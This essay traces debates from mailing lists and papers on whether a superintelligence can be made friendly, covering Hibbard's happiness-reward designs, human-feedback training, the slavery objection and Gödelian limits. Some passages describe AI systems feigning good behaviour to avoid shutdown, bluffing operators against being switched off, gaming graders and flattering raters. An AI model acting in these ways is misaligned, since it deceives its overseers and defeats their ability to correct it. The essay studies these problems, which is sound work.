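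Many different rules can fit the same labelled examples. A black-and-white picture of three pixels can take eight forms, and there are 2^8 = 256 ways to sort these into smiles and non-smiles. If people label five of the eight, 2^3 = 8 ways of sorting still fit every label. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and people can label only a negligible share of them. The rule the machine adopts therefore depends on how it generalises as well as on the labels.

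On 15 June Hibbard answered that people constantly depend on agreeing about categories, and manage to understand one another. If a machine were rewarded for agreeing with humans about categories, he argued, it would learn the human ones. Nobody considers a molecular smiley-face human, so the machine would not classify one as human either.

This is a good answer to whether a machine could understand what people mean, but it works less well where people have not reached agreement. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose feeding tube was the subject of a long court battle. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether withdrawing such treatment is murder, because the people who labelled them would never have had to consider the question. A superintelligence would create many more such cases.

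Hibbard's answer also does not show that the machine would act on its understanding. A machine could, without contradiction, be able to conquer the galaxy and still be rewarded by a crude test. In the 2001 design, simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then hard-wire the resulting recogniser into a much cleverer machine. That machine may realise that the recogniser is wrong about smiley-faces, but it has no reason to correct it, because the recogniser still determines what gets rewarded.

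This is clearer in a little-known exchange on SL4 than in the main debate. Robin Lee Powell, another member, objected that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. On 8 June Hibbard replied that Powell would plainly never do this to anybody. He asked why the machine, which would understand people's happiness as well as Powell did, would do something Powell could see they would not want. "Because *I* care about what people say they want," Powell answered, whereas the machine cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard replied that the machine would take what people say into account, since it is part of how they express their emotions. But a machine that treats a refusal only as evidence of unhappiness, and not as a reason to obey, can ignore it if it expects the person to be delighted afterwards.

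Bostrom had told Brown in 1999 that understanding was not enough without the will, and Powell drew the same distinction in his reply. Hibbard assumed throughout the exchange that a machine that understood human happiness would pursue it in the form people intended. Yudkowsky obscured this assumption by choosing an example that looks like a mistake in recognition. If Yudkowsky had started with Powell's example, Hibbard would not have made the charge of stupidity.

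The smiley-face machine would also have a reason to hide its intentions. A reader of *Magical Categories* pointed out that the smiles it could get by pleasing its programmers would be trivial compared with those it could manufacture later. If honest service produced a million smiles and control of the galaxy produced 10^20, even a one-in-a-billion chance of control would be worth 10^11 smiles, or 100,000 times as much as the service. The machine would behave well mainly to avoid being switched off, so the programmers could learn almost nothing about its goal from its good behaviour.

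### Hibbard's revisions

By June 2006 Hibbard had already changed the design. In a 2004 paper he replaced the fixed recogniser with one that kept learning. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. Another would learn how to behave, with happiness as the reward. He now rejected hard-wired recognition, although he was not sure it would inevitably fail.

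A recogniser that keeps learning can correct early mistakes and keep up as people change. But under this design, only those the machine already counts as human can vote on who is human. If it makes things that pass the current test and always agree with it, they can outvote everyone else, as copied minds could have under Bostrom's 1998 plan for democratic control. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the old design. He predicted that the machine would make molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of molecular smiley-faces. His 2002 objection is also stronger here than against the first version, because a machine that values happiness as it now defines it has a reason to stop people from changing the definition.

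On 7 June Hibbard listed six conditions for a stronger proposal that he wanted his critic to attack instead. The machine would recognise people's emotions as accurately as any human, keep relearning how to do so, and model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, combine people's happiness by averaging or some similar method, and give unhappiness extra weight. Yudkowsky called this rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

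He was too dismissive, because one of the conditions solves a problem that Hibbard had raised in 2001. Suppose there are two people, with happiness of 8 and 2 out of 10, for an average of 5. If the unhappy one dies and no longer counts, the average rises to 8. If the dead count as 0, it falls to 4, and the machine has no reason to kill anyone. But averaging also gives the machine a reason to manufacture ecstatic people, since adding a third person at 10 raises the average to about 6.7 even if the original two gain nothing. Counting the dead as 0 would also give it a strong reason to keep people alive against their will.

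To deal with drugs and pleasure centres, Hibbard proposed in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) that the machine look for expressions of long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. He gave this up in September 2012, when he admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) that the machine would maximise its reward by changing people so that they were easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal AI and to a paper by Daniel Dewey. The point is also close to the question Yudkowsky had asked in December 2002.

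Hibbard added that his admission made the smiley-face argument "moot". The admission is better seen as the strongest version of that argument. The new machine correctly identifies who is human and who is satisfied, and its victims really are content. It goes wrong because its goal covers their satisfaction but not whether they wanted to become so easily satisfied. Hibbard had accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion about his design while still rejecting the example. That December the Singularity Institute gave its prize for the best AI safety paper at a conference to the paper in which he set out a replacement for that design, and he became a research associate of the institute, which he had been criticising since 2003.

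### The same argument in 2013

The example caused the same confusion among people who knew far more about machine learning than most list members did. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy as long as that is its only way to make them smile, but later fills the world with smiley-faces.

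Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei said its model of the world was very brittle. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smiley-face perfectly well. He said the programmers had misunderstood the AI, because they had watched it produce happiness 10,000 times and assumed that happiness was its goal.

Steinhardt's better objection was that a superintelligence would have to be robust. The world changes all the time, and a system that broke whenever its surroundings changed would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that this holds for beliefs but not for values. A machine that thinks things fall upwards soon finds out that it is wrong, because "reality bites back". If somebody changed a tenth of its values, it would have no evidence that anything was wrong, even with the other nine-tenths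 intact. This is a strong reply about superintelligence, but it leaves out the people around a weaker machine, who can correct it as long as the fault shows in its behaviour.

By the end of this part of the conversation, Steinhardt had nearly reached Powell's distinction. He expected an AI to learn all the categories people care about, if only to predict what people would do, but said nothing would connect those categories to its actions. Yudkowsky added that the category of what humans approve of would include "all the ways you fool humans", because a machine that left these out would predict approval badly. Karnofsky asked whether real flourishing wasn't a natural category too, and Amodei pointed out that a crack addict's brain works very differently from that of a person with a fulfilled life. They were probably right that a machine could learn to tell the two apart, but rewarding it for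 approval would still not make it prefer the fulfilled life.

### Training on human approval

Companies now train chatbots by a method similar to Hibbard's. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. As in the 2001 column, one machine learns to recognise signs of human approval, and its scores become another machine's reward. Collecting new ratings as the chatbot changes resembles the 2004 version. But the raters judge single answers rather than how well their lives are going, and developers can stop the training and correct the reward.

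Hibbard was largely right that machines would come to understand what people mean. Today's chatbots can explain why somebody who asks for happy people does not want a galaxy of smiley-faces. But they learned this mostly by predicting vast amounts of human writing, before anybody rated their answers, whereas Hibbard expected the understanding to come from reinforcement.

Approval has been a less reliable guide to what people want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Users in small trials had liked the new version, though some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off. People gave high ratings to answers that served them badly, which is a mild case of what Yudkowsky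 had described in 2013.

The same kind of training can also reduce the problem. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for flattery and used the scores as a reward. The company reported that flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in tests designed to provoke them. This worked because people had noticed the fault and could measure it, which they could not do with a machine that was hiding it.

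The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues separate understanding from motivation more clearly than any evidence Hibbard and Yudkowsky had. The late version of the model could evidently keep its promise to the supervisor, but whether it did depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. GPT-4o's flattery is more direct evidence about human approval, because the study concerned graders in general rather than human raters in particular.

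There is no evidence that this kind of training owes anything to Hibbard. Christiano, Amodei and colleagues applied human comparisons to modern reinforcement learning in a 2017 paper, which they presented as part of an existing line of research on learning from people's ratings and rankings. Amodei had argued about the smiley-faces in 2013, so at least one of them knew the objection. But people often repeated the example without naming Hibbard, and Yudkowsky's *Happiness maximizer* attributes the idea only to "one early proposal". Hibbard does not seem to have claimed credit either. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his list of his own writings with entries up to 2025, says that Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* vindicates ideas in Hibbard's 2012 paper, but makes no such claim about training on human feedback. The most likely explanation for the resemblance is that reinforcement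 learning needs a reward, and people's reactions are an obvious source of one when nobody can write it down.

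## Moral and political objections to building a controlled mind

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to make a machine care about people, but both assumed that people had the right to decide what a machine cares about. Some list members disputed this, arguing that a machine clever enough to be dangerous might also be a person, in which case controlling it would be slavery. Other critics worried less about the machine than about its makers, a small group who would be choosing the future for everybody else.

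### Whether anyone could own a superintelligence

In late September 2000 the Extropians discussed why an AI would want to be friendly. J. R. Molloy thought people should make the AIs' lives as pleasant as possible and let them know whom to thank. "They'll love us for making them happy," he wrote. Leitl answered that this could work only while the AIs remained people's equals, because they would leave people behind once they began to improve themselves.

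Two days later Molloy said that a robot was his because he had bought it. Samantha Atkins replied that as the robot approached human intelligence, he would sound to it like a slave-holder, and that nobody should buy or sell conscious beings of that level. Leitl objected instead that nobody can own something much smarter than themselves: "It owns you, not you it." Molloy told Atkins that people had been buying and selling his intellectual output for most of his life. But he could have stopped selling his work, which a robot owned by its buyer cannot do.

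Samantha Atkins's moral objection applies even if control works, while Leitl's argument does not depend on control being wrong. If Leitl is right about superintelligence, the moral objection matters most for earlier machines, which might be intelligent enough to count as persons but still weak enough for people to control. In November 2000, a list member predicted such a period, writing that the first AI "will probably be a slave, at least at first". The writer thought people who lusted for power would keep control of it, if necessary by merging with the latest AIs.

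Molloy also pointed out that clever people often work for rich people who are less clever. Leitl asked, "Do you work for rabbits?" The clever employee needs the employer's money, which is worth having because shops accept it and the police protect it. A rabbit has nothing comparable to offer. Molloy was relying on the kind of institutions Hanson had defended in 1996, but these protect the less clever party only while the cleverer one needs them.

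### Special laws for robots

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman wrote about cruelty to robots in the epilogue to a 1978 book. In *Why Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics Are Unethical* (2006), he compared the laws to racism. He argued that if a robot is as intelligent as a person, has been around as long and has as many friends and dependants, the same ethical rules should apply to both.

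Frank Sudia made a similar point about the law in an essay for the Lifeboat Foundation. He asked on what basis people could require an AI to do more than act justly, when they rarely require more of powerful humans. But he also expected AIs to weigh the likely rewards and penalties of betrayal, as people do, and he noted that justice often favours the more intelligent party.

Sudia's doubts are a problem for Sloman's equal treatment. Ordinary laws suit people who can hold one another to account, and societies already impose extra duties on those who can do unusual damage, such as airline pilots. A special rule for superintelligences therefore need not be prejudice against machines if it would also apply to a human with the same power. Asimov's first law, against harming people, might pass this test, but his second law, which makes every robot obey every human, does not, because nobody would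 impose it on a pilot.

The physicist David Deutsch, whose 1997 book *The Fabric of Reality* had its own discussion list, went further. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that a machine able to create new explanations would be a person, and that taking away its computer could amount to murder or slavery. Deutsch had helped to found Taking Children Seriously, a movement against coercing children, and in the essay he rejected the idea of education as instruction for both machines and children. He dismissed both Asimov's laws and the fear that a machine might turn the universe into paperclips. In his view, evil ideas are an old danger, and the remedy is a society that keeps improving its ideas.

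Deutsch's comparison has the same gap as Brin's plan to raise an AI like a child, because an AI's makers would have to supply the dispositions that a child inherits. Even if they built only a process for learning, they would still decide what makes it favor one idea over another. Marchal's later advice on the Everything List to educate machines has the same gap.

The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton argued in *All you need is love*, a blog post from about November 2007, that an AI could be neither our slave nor our master, and that people should aim for mutual love. A reader, Phillip Helbig, replied that Asimov's laws were easier to grasp than love and probably easier to implement. Templeton's aim answers the moral objection better than the laws do, but it has the same difficulty, because a designer would have to know how to make an AI love people.

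### Why a made mind might not resent its makers

The usual reply to the slavery objection, which Bostrom gave Brown in 1999, is that a mind made to want something is not being forced to do it. A slave-holder overrules what the slave already wants, but a friendly machine would want nothing until its designers built it, so they would have nothing to overrule.

Yudkowsky developed this reply from 2001 on. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, quotes his argument that people resent exploitation and low status because their ancestors evolved amid tribal politics. An AI would have no such ancestors. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky added that people tend to picture a program as orders to a little ghost inside the computer, which may refuse to obey. He wrote that there is no ghost and that "the program *is* the AI."

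Yudkowsky also denied that a friendly AI had to be obedient. When Leitl remarked in early 2001 that any useful AI would be uncontrollable, Yudkowsky replied that Martin Luther King and Gandhi had been altruistic without being docile or controllable. In June 2002 he called it a straw man to suppose that Friendly AI required limits on how a mind could grow, and he dismissed Asimov's laws as science-fictional folly. A machine like King would help people because it cared about them, and might refuse an unjust order from its makers. Some LessWrong readers still preferred the name "slave AI", because they saw neither friendship nor mutual benefit in the plan.

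The reply assumes that resentment will not appear unless somebody puts it in. Members of extropy-chat argued about a related question in a 2007 thread on whether unfriendly AI was a mistaken idea. John K. Clark, who also posted on the Everything List, had stressed that emotion evolved before intelligence. Another member, Lee Corbin, had once agreed with him that thinking might require emotion, because of a gambling experiment by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and colleagues.

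*Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea* (Papaioannou, 2007) reproduced an account of the experiment, in which players chose cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card and the others $50, but the $100 decks also carried penalties so large that players who kept choosing them lost money in the long run. By about the tenth card, healthy players' skin showed a stress response before they reached for a bad deck, although they could not yet say what was wrong with it. Six patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes never showed this response, and the three who eventually worked out which decks were bad still chose badly.

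Papaioannou noted that a later study had disputed some of the findings. He accepted that people need emotion for motivation, but he thought no programmer would solve the card game by first inventing an electronic equivalent of emotion. He seems right about the card game. The patients had lost part of a system that connects what humans know with what they do. A machine also needs something to make that connection, but it need not include anger at taking orders.

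The argument from evolution is weaker for today's language models than for the kind of mind Yudkowsky imagined in 2001, one designed by programmers. Language models learn from the writing of people who evolved to resent exploitation, and can pick up what such people say and do. This does not show that the models feel anything, but their makers can no longer assume that a model won't rebel just because nobody programmed it to.

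### A person bred to serve

A hypothetical company edits human embryos so that the children grow up wanting nothing more than to clean other people's houses. Nobody threatens them, and they are free to leave but never want to. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society that depends on conditioned workers, and few readers have taken the workers' contentment as a defence of it. The usual reply, however, implies that the company has not forced anybody to do anything.

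The children's loss of the wider interests they would otherwise have had cannot fully explain why the project seems wrong. The project would hardly seem better if the company had assembled the children's DNA from scratch, with no original embryos to damage. An AI likewise has no earlier or normal version that its makers have diminished.

A more convincing objection is that the company created people as equipment and gave them too little concern for themselves. They cannot seriously ask whether they should do something else, because the company designed them to always conclude that they should clean. Both complaints would apply to an AI that was a person. The usual reply therefore answers the charge of coercion, but the makers may still have done wrong in some other way.

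Yudkowsky's comparison with King and Gandhi is more persuasive here. Parents who hope to raise a child with deep concern for others are not breeding a servant, as long as the child can also stand up for itself and question what people demand of it. A machine with that freedom might decide that its makers were wrong and act on that judgment. Designers can reduce this risk by making the machine more deferential, but that also makes it more like the cleaner.

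The reply also applies only if the machine turns out as its makers intended. If engineers discover that a running machine wants the wrong things and retrain it or lock it up, they are overruling wishes it already has. They would have to appeal to self-defence, as people do when they confine a dangerous human. That can be a good justification, but it permits only as much force as the danger requires, and it is weaker for people who created the danger.

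All of this matters morally only if the machine's interests count. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the two writers most closely associated with the control problem, considered that question worth discussing. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) covers both how to keep thinking machines from harming humans and what moral status the machines might have.

Another possibility is to build AI that is not a subject. Russell Wallace argued in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea* (2007) that AI would develop as an extension of the human mind, growing more useful to people at each step, so asking whether it was friendly was like asking whether it was clean-shaven. *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the philosophy-of-mind blog Conscious Entities, argued that if "slave machines that lack agency" can supply great speed and imagination, people can use them too, and a rebellious AI has no natural advantage.

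This would remove the moral objection if it worked, because a tool without agency cannot be enslaved. In 2014 Terren Suydam, a member of the Everything List, similarly expected "highly complicated slaves" to need a different architecture from a truly autonomous mind. Menezes replied that somebody would still have to give these slaves a utility function. Even without a point of view, a tool that plans and acts over a long period can cause harm if its goal is badly chosen. People may also find it hard to tell when a tool has acquired a point of view.

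### Living under a kind master

In August 1996 a list member was willing to live as a superintelligence's pet, if it allowed enough freedom. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that this would itself be slavery, with humans as the slaves. He drew on the republican theory of freedom associated with Philip Pettit. On this theory, people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere in their choices without having to respect their interests as they themselves see them. This is true even if the power is never used, so people living under a benevolent dictator are still unfree.

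Citizens of a good republic also live under a powerful government, but they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Pettit's informal test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thought nobody could pass this test with a superintelligence, because even if it asked people what they wanted and carried out their decisions, it would do so only as long as it wished. The democratic veto that Bostrom proposed in 1998 has the same weakness, since humans could not enforce it.

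Yudkowsky may have sympathized with part of Sparrow's objection. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) reports that Yudkowsky traced his libertarian politics to a childhood in which he learned that loving people can do a lot of damage when they don't understand the person they are trying to help. Sparrow's objection, however, applies even when the helper understands perfectly.

Sparrow considered a machine that could never want to act against people. He doubted that such a machine would be a genuine agent, or that anybody could impose the limit, and he warned that it would preserve any mistake about human interests. Together, his argument and the slavery objection leave designers open to criticism either way. People live at the mercy of a machine that is free to turn against them, but Deutsch could call the machine a slave if its makers have removed even the possibility of wanting to.

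Sparrow concluded that anybody who takes superintelligence seriously has strong reason to stop the research that might produce it. Stopping would avoid both kinds of slavery, but only if everybody stops. If somebody else would build the machine anyway, a friendly master is better than a hostile one. Clark (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, accepted that AI might cause human extinction but thought that, for practical and theoretical reasons, none of the restrictions proposed in a recent article could significantly reduce the danger. He had written to *Science* about the article, whose proposals seemed to him close to a shutdown of AI research.

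Hanson's plan for many AIs that police one another partly answers Sparrow, who wrote mostly as if people would face a single power. If one machine mistreated people, they might appeal to its rivals. Like a small country among large ones, they would have less freedom than citizens of a republic but more than pets.

### Whose purposes the machine would serve

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several Extropians, published his essay in the same month as Molloy's remarks about owning a robot. He admired the Extropians' energy but thought they lacked compassion. His main evidence was a 1993 interview in which the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of robots. Moravec called these effects largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". When Dery said he would not equate extinct reptiles with people at the bottom of society,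 Moravec replied that he would.

Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. He also described a friend, the computer scientist Sasha Chislenko, who once said, half in jest, that people who could not pay for air should suffocate, but who was kind and generous in ordinary life and gave away his ideas for free. Goertzel therefore objected mainly to the libertarian creed. Libertarians could argue that unrestricted technology would eventually enrich the poor, and he thought this argument was wrong but plausible. However, they said so little about how this would happen that he wondered whether they took it seriously.

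The 1996 debate on controlling AI both supports and weakens this criticism. Voss, More and Bostrom all rejected the idea that humans were disposable. But Voss spoke of his own life and the lives of people he cared about, and More spoke of his wish to go on living. Hardly anyone in that debate discussed what a superintelligence should do for people who had never heard of the list.

More addressed the charge of ruthlessness in an essay that Goertzel quoted, writing that the ideal Extropian was not "the blond beast and plunderer" and would "exude benevolence". Other transhumanists proposed different politics. James Hughes, a sociologist and later executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) for democratic regulation and for making new technologies available to everyone. Hughes's position answers Goertzel better than More's does, because it does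 not depend on the winners being generous.

Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric in California, used his blog to attack what he called "superlative" technology talk, in which real questions about medicine or computing turn into hopes of superintelligence, endless life and unlimited wealth. He considered this a substitute for religion that distracted people from political choices they already faced. In *democracy at thetranshumapalooza* (2007), he argued that transhumanists' technocratic elitism suited established interests, which wanted the powerful to believe that ordinary people were too ill-informed to have a say. He predicted that transhumanist organisations would therefore receive a good deal of money.

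Some of his readers accepted much of his criticism. One agreed that libertarian dogma was common among transhumanists and that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected politics, but answered that many movements resemble religions in some respects, so critics still had to examine whether machines could rapidly improve themselves. Another critic, asked how unlikely he thought the transhumanists' projections were, objected that a number would give a false sense of precision, but then said there was zero chance that a lone amateur would accidentally build an AI over the Christmas holiday. The first reader agreed that the chance was close to zero, but thought that research on the implications of AI could still make later corporate or military projects safer.

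The critic's estimate of zero probability applies only to the careless amateur, not to the large projects that concerned the reader, and even a small chance of catastrophe from those may deserve some attention. Carrico's point about democracy does not depend on the odds. The public should help decide how money is spent on computing even if superintelligence is impossible, and it has more at stake if superintelligence is possible. His prediction about money came true, though donors' fear of AI and investors' hopes of profit explain much of that without elitism.

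List members had raised the issue of power themselves. In October 2001 Alex Bokov suggested that corporations and governments were already a kind of collective intelligence, and that anyone who found a way to make them friendly would have something like a plan for AI. The comparison is useful because a company can pursue a goal that none of its employees would choose. But a company depends on its employees, who can leak documents or go on strike, and an AI may not depend on people in this way.

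Hibbard took the argument further in his 2003 *SIAI critique*, which accused the Singularity Institute of contempt for the democratic process. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers far beyond an ordinary researcher's budget. Wealthy organisations would get the necessary ideas by hiring researchers, buying their results or reading what they published, and governments might seize the work, as they had with cryptography in the 1970s. The organisations would then build their own values into the machines. He believed only a strong public movement could force governments to require that the machines protect everybody's interests.

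Yudkowsky answered that people trying to build an AI for profit or military power would be dangerous mainly because they did not understand AI well enough to avoid destroying the world. He may be right about the first careless attempt, but his answer depends on anyone with enough understanding also having generous aims. A company could learn to control its machine perfectly and use it against its customers, and solving the control problem would make this easier.

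Hibbard's forecast about money and computers has largely proved correct. A few rich companies now build the most capable models, and their employees write the documents describing how the models should behave. Sparrow adds that writers on Friendly AI may have had a convenient reason to overlook domination, because many of them receive money from organisations that already have great power over their users.

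In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians list that used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Critics including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have used the list's history to argue that the pursuit of superintelligence has roots in eugenics.

### Rights and welfare as questions of safety

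The lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein revived a version of Hanson's plan in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argued that the law should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Their argument is about what an AI with its own goals would do if its owners could switch it off or rewrite it at will, so it does not require AIs to be conscious.

In a simple game, people and an AI can each attack or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 2 points. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack. If legal rights let them trade, each gets 2 more points when both hold back. Each then gets 4 from peace, compared with 3 from a surprise attack, so neither has a reason to attack as long as it trusts the other to hold back.

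Leitl's point about rabbits still applies, because trade worth 2 to an AI will not stop it from attacking once it is so strong that a successful attack is worth 10. Rights are more promising for a period when AIs can cause serious harm but still need what people can offer. Rights also do less for a machine like the contented cleaner, which would have no use for its wages.

Some users have applied the slavery objection to themselves. *Deontic Explorations In "Paying To Talk To Slaves"*, a post on LessWrong, records a user asking GPT-4 whether it is moral to pay a slave master to talk to a "genius slave". The user wanted a rule of conduct that even the slave could endorse. GPT-4's endorsement would be poor evidence that such a rule was fair, because OpenAI had trained the model to give answers people liked.

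AI companies now disagree openly about how to treat their models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty to its models, with exceptions for research and dark fiction, as Business Standard (October 2026) reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*. The company says it is highly uncertain whether the models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues that the models are not conscious and cannot suffer. He also warned that a model trained to believe its welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot (December 2026) in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*.

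Suleyman's warning is the opposite of Molloy's hope that happy machines would be friendly. Researchers could test part of the warning with the method that Højmark and colleagues used for reward-seeking. They would give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether its welfare matters, then compare how the copies respond to a shutdown order. The warning applies less directly to Anthropic's ban, which restricts what users may do and need not change what the models learn about themselves. But companies may train later models on news reports about the ban.

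## Whether friendliness can be programmed: the Everything List, 2014 to 2016

The moral critics mostly assumed that somebody could build a controlled machine. Two regulars on the Everything List came to doubt this. Marchal, who worked at IRIDIA, an AI laboratory in Brussels, argued in 2014 that people could not program virtue into a machine, though they might be able to teach a machine virtue. Menezes, a researcher in Berlin who had experience evolving computer programs, argued in 2016 that a superintelligence would eventually discard any values its makers gave it.

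### Marchal's answer to Meeker

In mid-January 2014 Brent Meeker, another regular, forwarded MIRI's summary of the conversation in which Yudkowsky, Steinhardt and Amodei had argued about the smiling faces. Meeker (2014) picked out a passage about a machine that only answers questions. Steinhardt suggested asking it what the world would be like in 20 years. Yudkowsky imagined it replying that tiny machines would have consumed the Earth. Amodei said people would then reject the plan and change the design, and that they could always shut the machine off. Yudkowsky suggested first asking what would happen if they did, to which the machine might reply that the Earth would be consumed in 19 years instead.

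That answer could be an honest forecast, because somebody else might build a worse machine, or a bluff, and the operators cannot tell which from the answer alone. Meeker wondered whether Marchal's theory might prove that there is no way to ensure friendliness.

The theory starts from mechanism, the hypothesis that a mind is a computation, so a person could survive having their brain replaced by a suitable computer. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, Marchal argued that if this is true, physical laws and private sensations arise from relations between numbers. The theory bears on friendliness because it addresses what a machine can know about itself. Marchal was interested in "Löbian" machines, named after the logician Martin Löb, which can prove things about the limits of their own reasoning. Marchal (2018) gave the example of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the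 whole numbers, which proves that if it is consistent, it cannot be complete.

Marchal (2014) told Meeker that nobody could guarantee a machine's friendliness, but that people could make unfriendliness much less likely by being "polite and respectful", an approach that also works on humans and animals. He thought built-in instincts of the kind Asimov suggested would work for a while, but that in the long run the machines would not appreciate them, and this might make them unfriendly sooner. He called love and all the virtues "arguably NOT programmable", but said humans and machines could learn them by example and practice.

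The post gives no derivation and only mentions mechanism and Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue that considers whether knowledge is true belief with an account of why it is true. In Marchal's version, a machine knows a statement if it can prove the statement and the statement is true. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements. A machine can therefore define what it can prove but not what it knows. Marchal presumably thought that virtue is undefinable in the same way.

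### What the theorems rule out

Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, briefly states Kurt Gödel's two theorems about formal theories of arithmetic. The first is that every such theory, if it is consistent, has a true sentence that it cannot prove. The second is that the statement that the theory is consistent is one of these sentences.

Neither theorem is about friendliness. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf wrote in *God, the Devil, and Godel* that people usually draw philosophical conclusions from Gödel by combining an interpretation of what he proved with a philosophical premise. Marchal's premise is that virtue, like truth, cannot be defined, and his conclusion depends almost entirely on it. But a machine that cannot define every truth about numbers may still be able to define a goal such as keeping its occupants alive.

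The existence of some unprovable truths also doesn't make any particular truth unprovable. For example, anybody can prove that a program that prints 0 for ever will never print 1. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 comes closest to what Meeker wanted. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No procedure could therefore sort all possible AIs into friendly and unfriendly ones. But engineers don't have to judge all possible AIs. They can develop one program together with a proof about it, and abandon any design for which the proof fails.

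The same distinction answers a list member's objection, in *Observation versus assumption*, that nobody could tell whether something was a Löbian machine. No general test exists, but Peano arithmetic is a known example of such a machine. The distinction also answers Stephen Paul King's September 2014 argument that a mind is inherently unpredictable because computers cannot all simulate one another exactly. A machine's makers don't need to predict everything else it does to show that it will never do one particular thing.

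Gödel's second theorem does cause trouble for a machine that redesigns itself. Suppose the machine will accept a successor only if it can prove the successor safe, and the successor also acts only on what it can prove. To approve the successor, the machine must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, this would amount to proving its own axioms consistent, which the theorem rules out. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but the next one would have to be weaker still. Researchers at MIRI were already working on this problem in 2013, though nobody on the list seems to have noticed how close Meeker's question was to their work. The problem prevents the machine from proving its successor safe in this way, but it does not show that the successor would be unfriendly.

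Marchal was probably right that nobody can guarantee friendliness, but the reasons are more ordinary than his. A proof covers only what is in the specification, and it assumes that the hardware works. John Fox, who had worked on medical AI for decades, made a similar case in an interview with MIRI. Meeker forwarded the interview on 5 September 2014, and Suydam (2014) later quoted Meeker's message. Fox thought guarantees might be impossible in principle. He said that people were not yet clear what "safe" meant in computational terms, and that a general AI would have to handle hazards its designers had not anticipated. He also remarked that steam engines got governors only after quite a few boiler explosions.

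The claim that people can teach virtue but not program it is hard to reconcile with mechanism. Suppose teachers raise a machine until it is reliably kind. If its mind is a computation, an engineer can save it to a disk and start a copy that is just as kind, although nobody has taught the copy anything. The saved file is a program for kindness. Marchal can therefore only mean that people could not write such a file directly, or could not recognise it by reading it. That is plausible, and developers today rely more on training than on written rules to make chatbots considerate. But it is a claim about the skill of programmers, and no theorem about machines supports it.

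### Who pays for the machine

The list's longest discussion of the subject began on 25 August 2014 with a news story about Bostrom's view that AI might doom humanity within a century. In the thread *AI Dooms Us*, Meeker quoted Bostrom as saying that a sane humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build one safely, and then perhaps wait another generation or two in case the reasoning was flawed. Bostrom did not think humanity was able to pause, and Meeker joked that Islamic State was working hard to produce a pause.

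Chris de Morsella wrote that American military and intelligence agencies were the main funders of AI, and that this guaranteed "the wrong kind of super-intelligence", one devoted to killing enemies. "We will get the kind of AI we pay for," he added the next day. Menezes asked why it mattered whether the military built it. He said that a sufficiently advanced AI, whoever built it, would see people as monkeys throwing rocks at each other and would find a way to take over their weapons.

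De Morsella's forecast about funding has not held up well, since commercial companies went on to build the most capable models. Fox's complaint was more accurate. He had expected AI firms to accept a duty of care like that of drug companies, but found that they put getting and keeping customers ahead of safety.

On 29 August de Morsella offered a better argument. He wrote that a superintelligence that grew out of existing software would at first have human fingerprints throughout its code and data, including the purposes for which people had built the parts. These initial conditions worried him because he did not know how such a mind would develop from them. The argument does not depend on who funds the work, and it applies quite well to models that learn from human writing.

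### The cleaning machine and the helicopter

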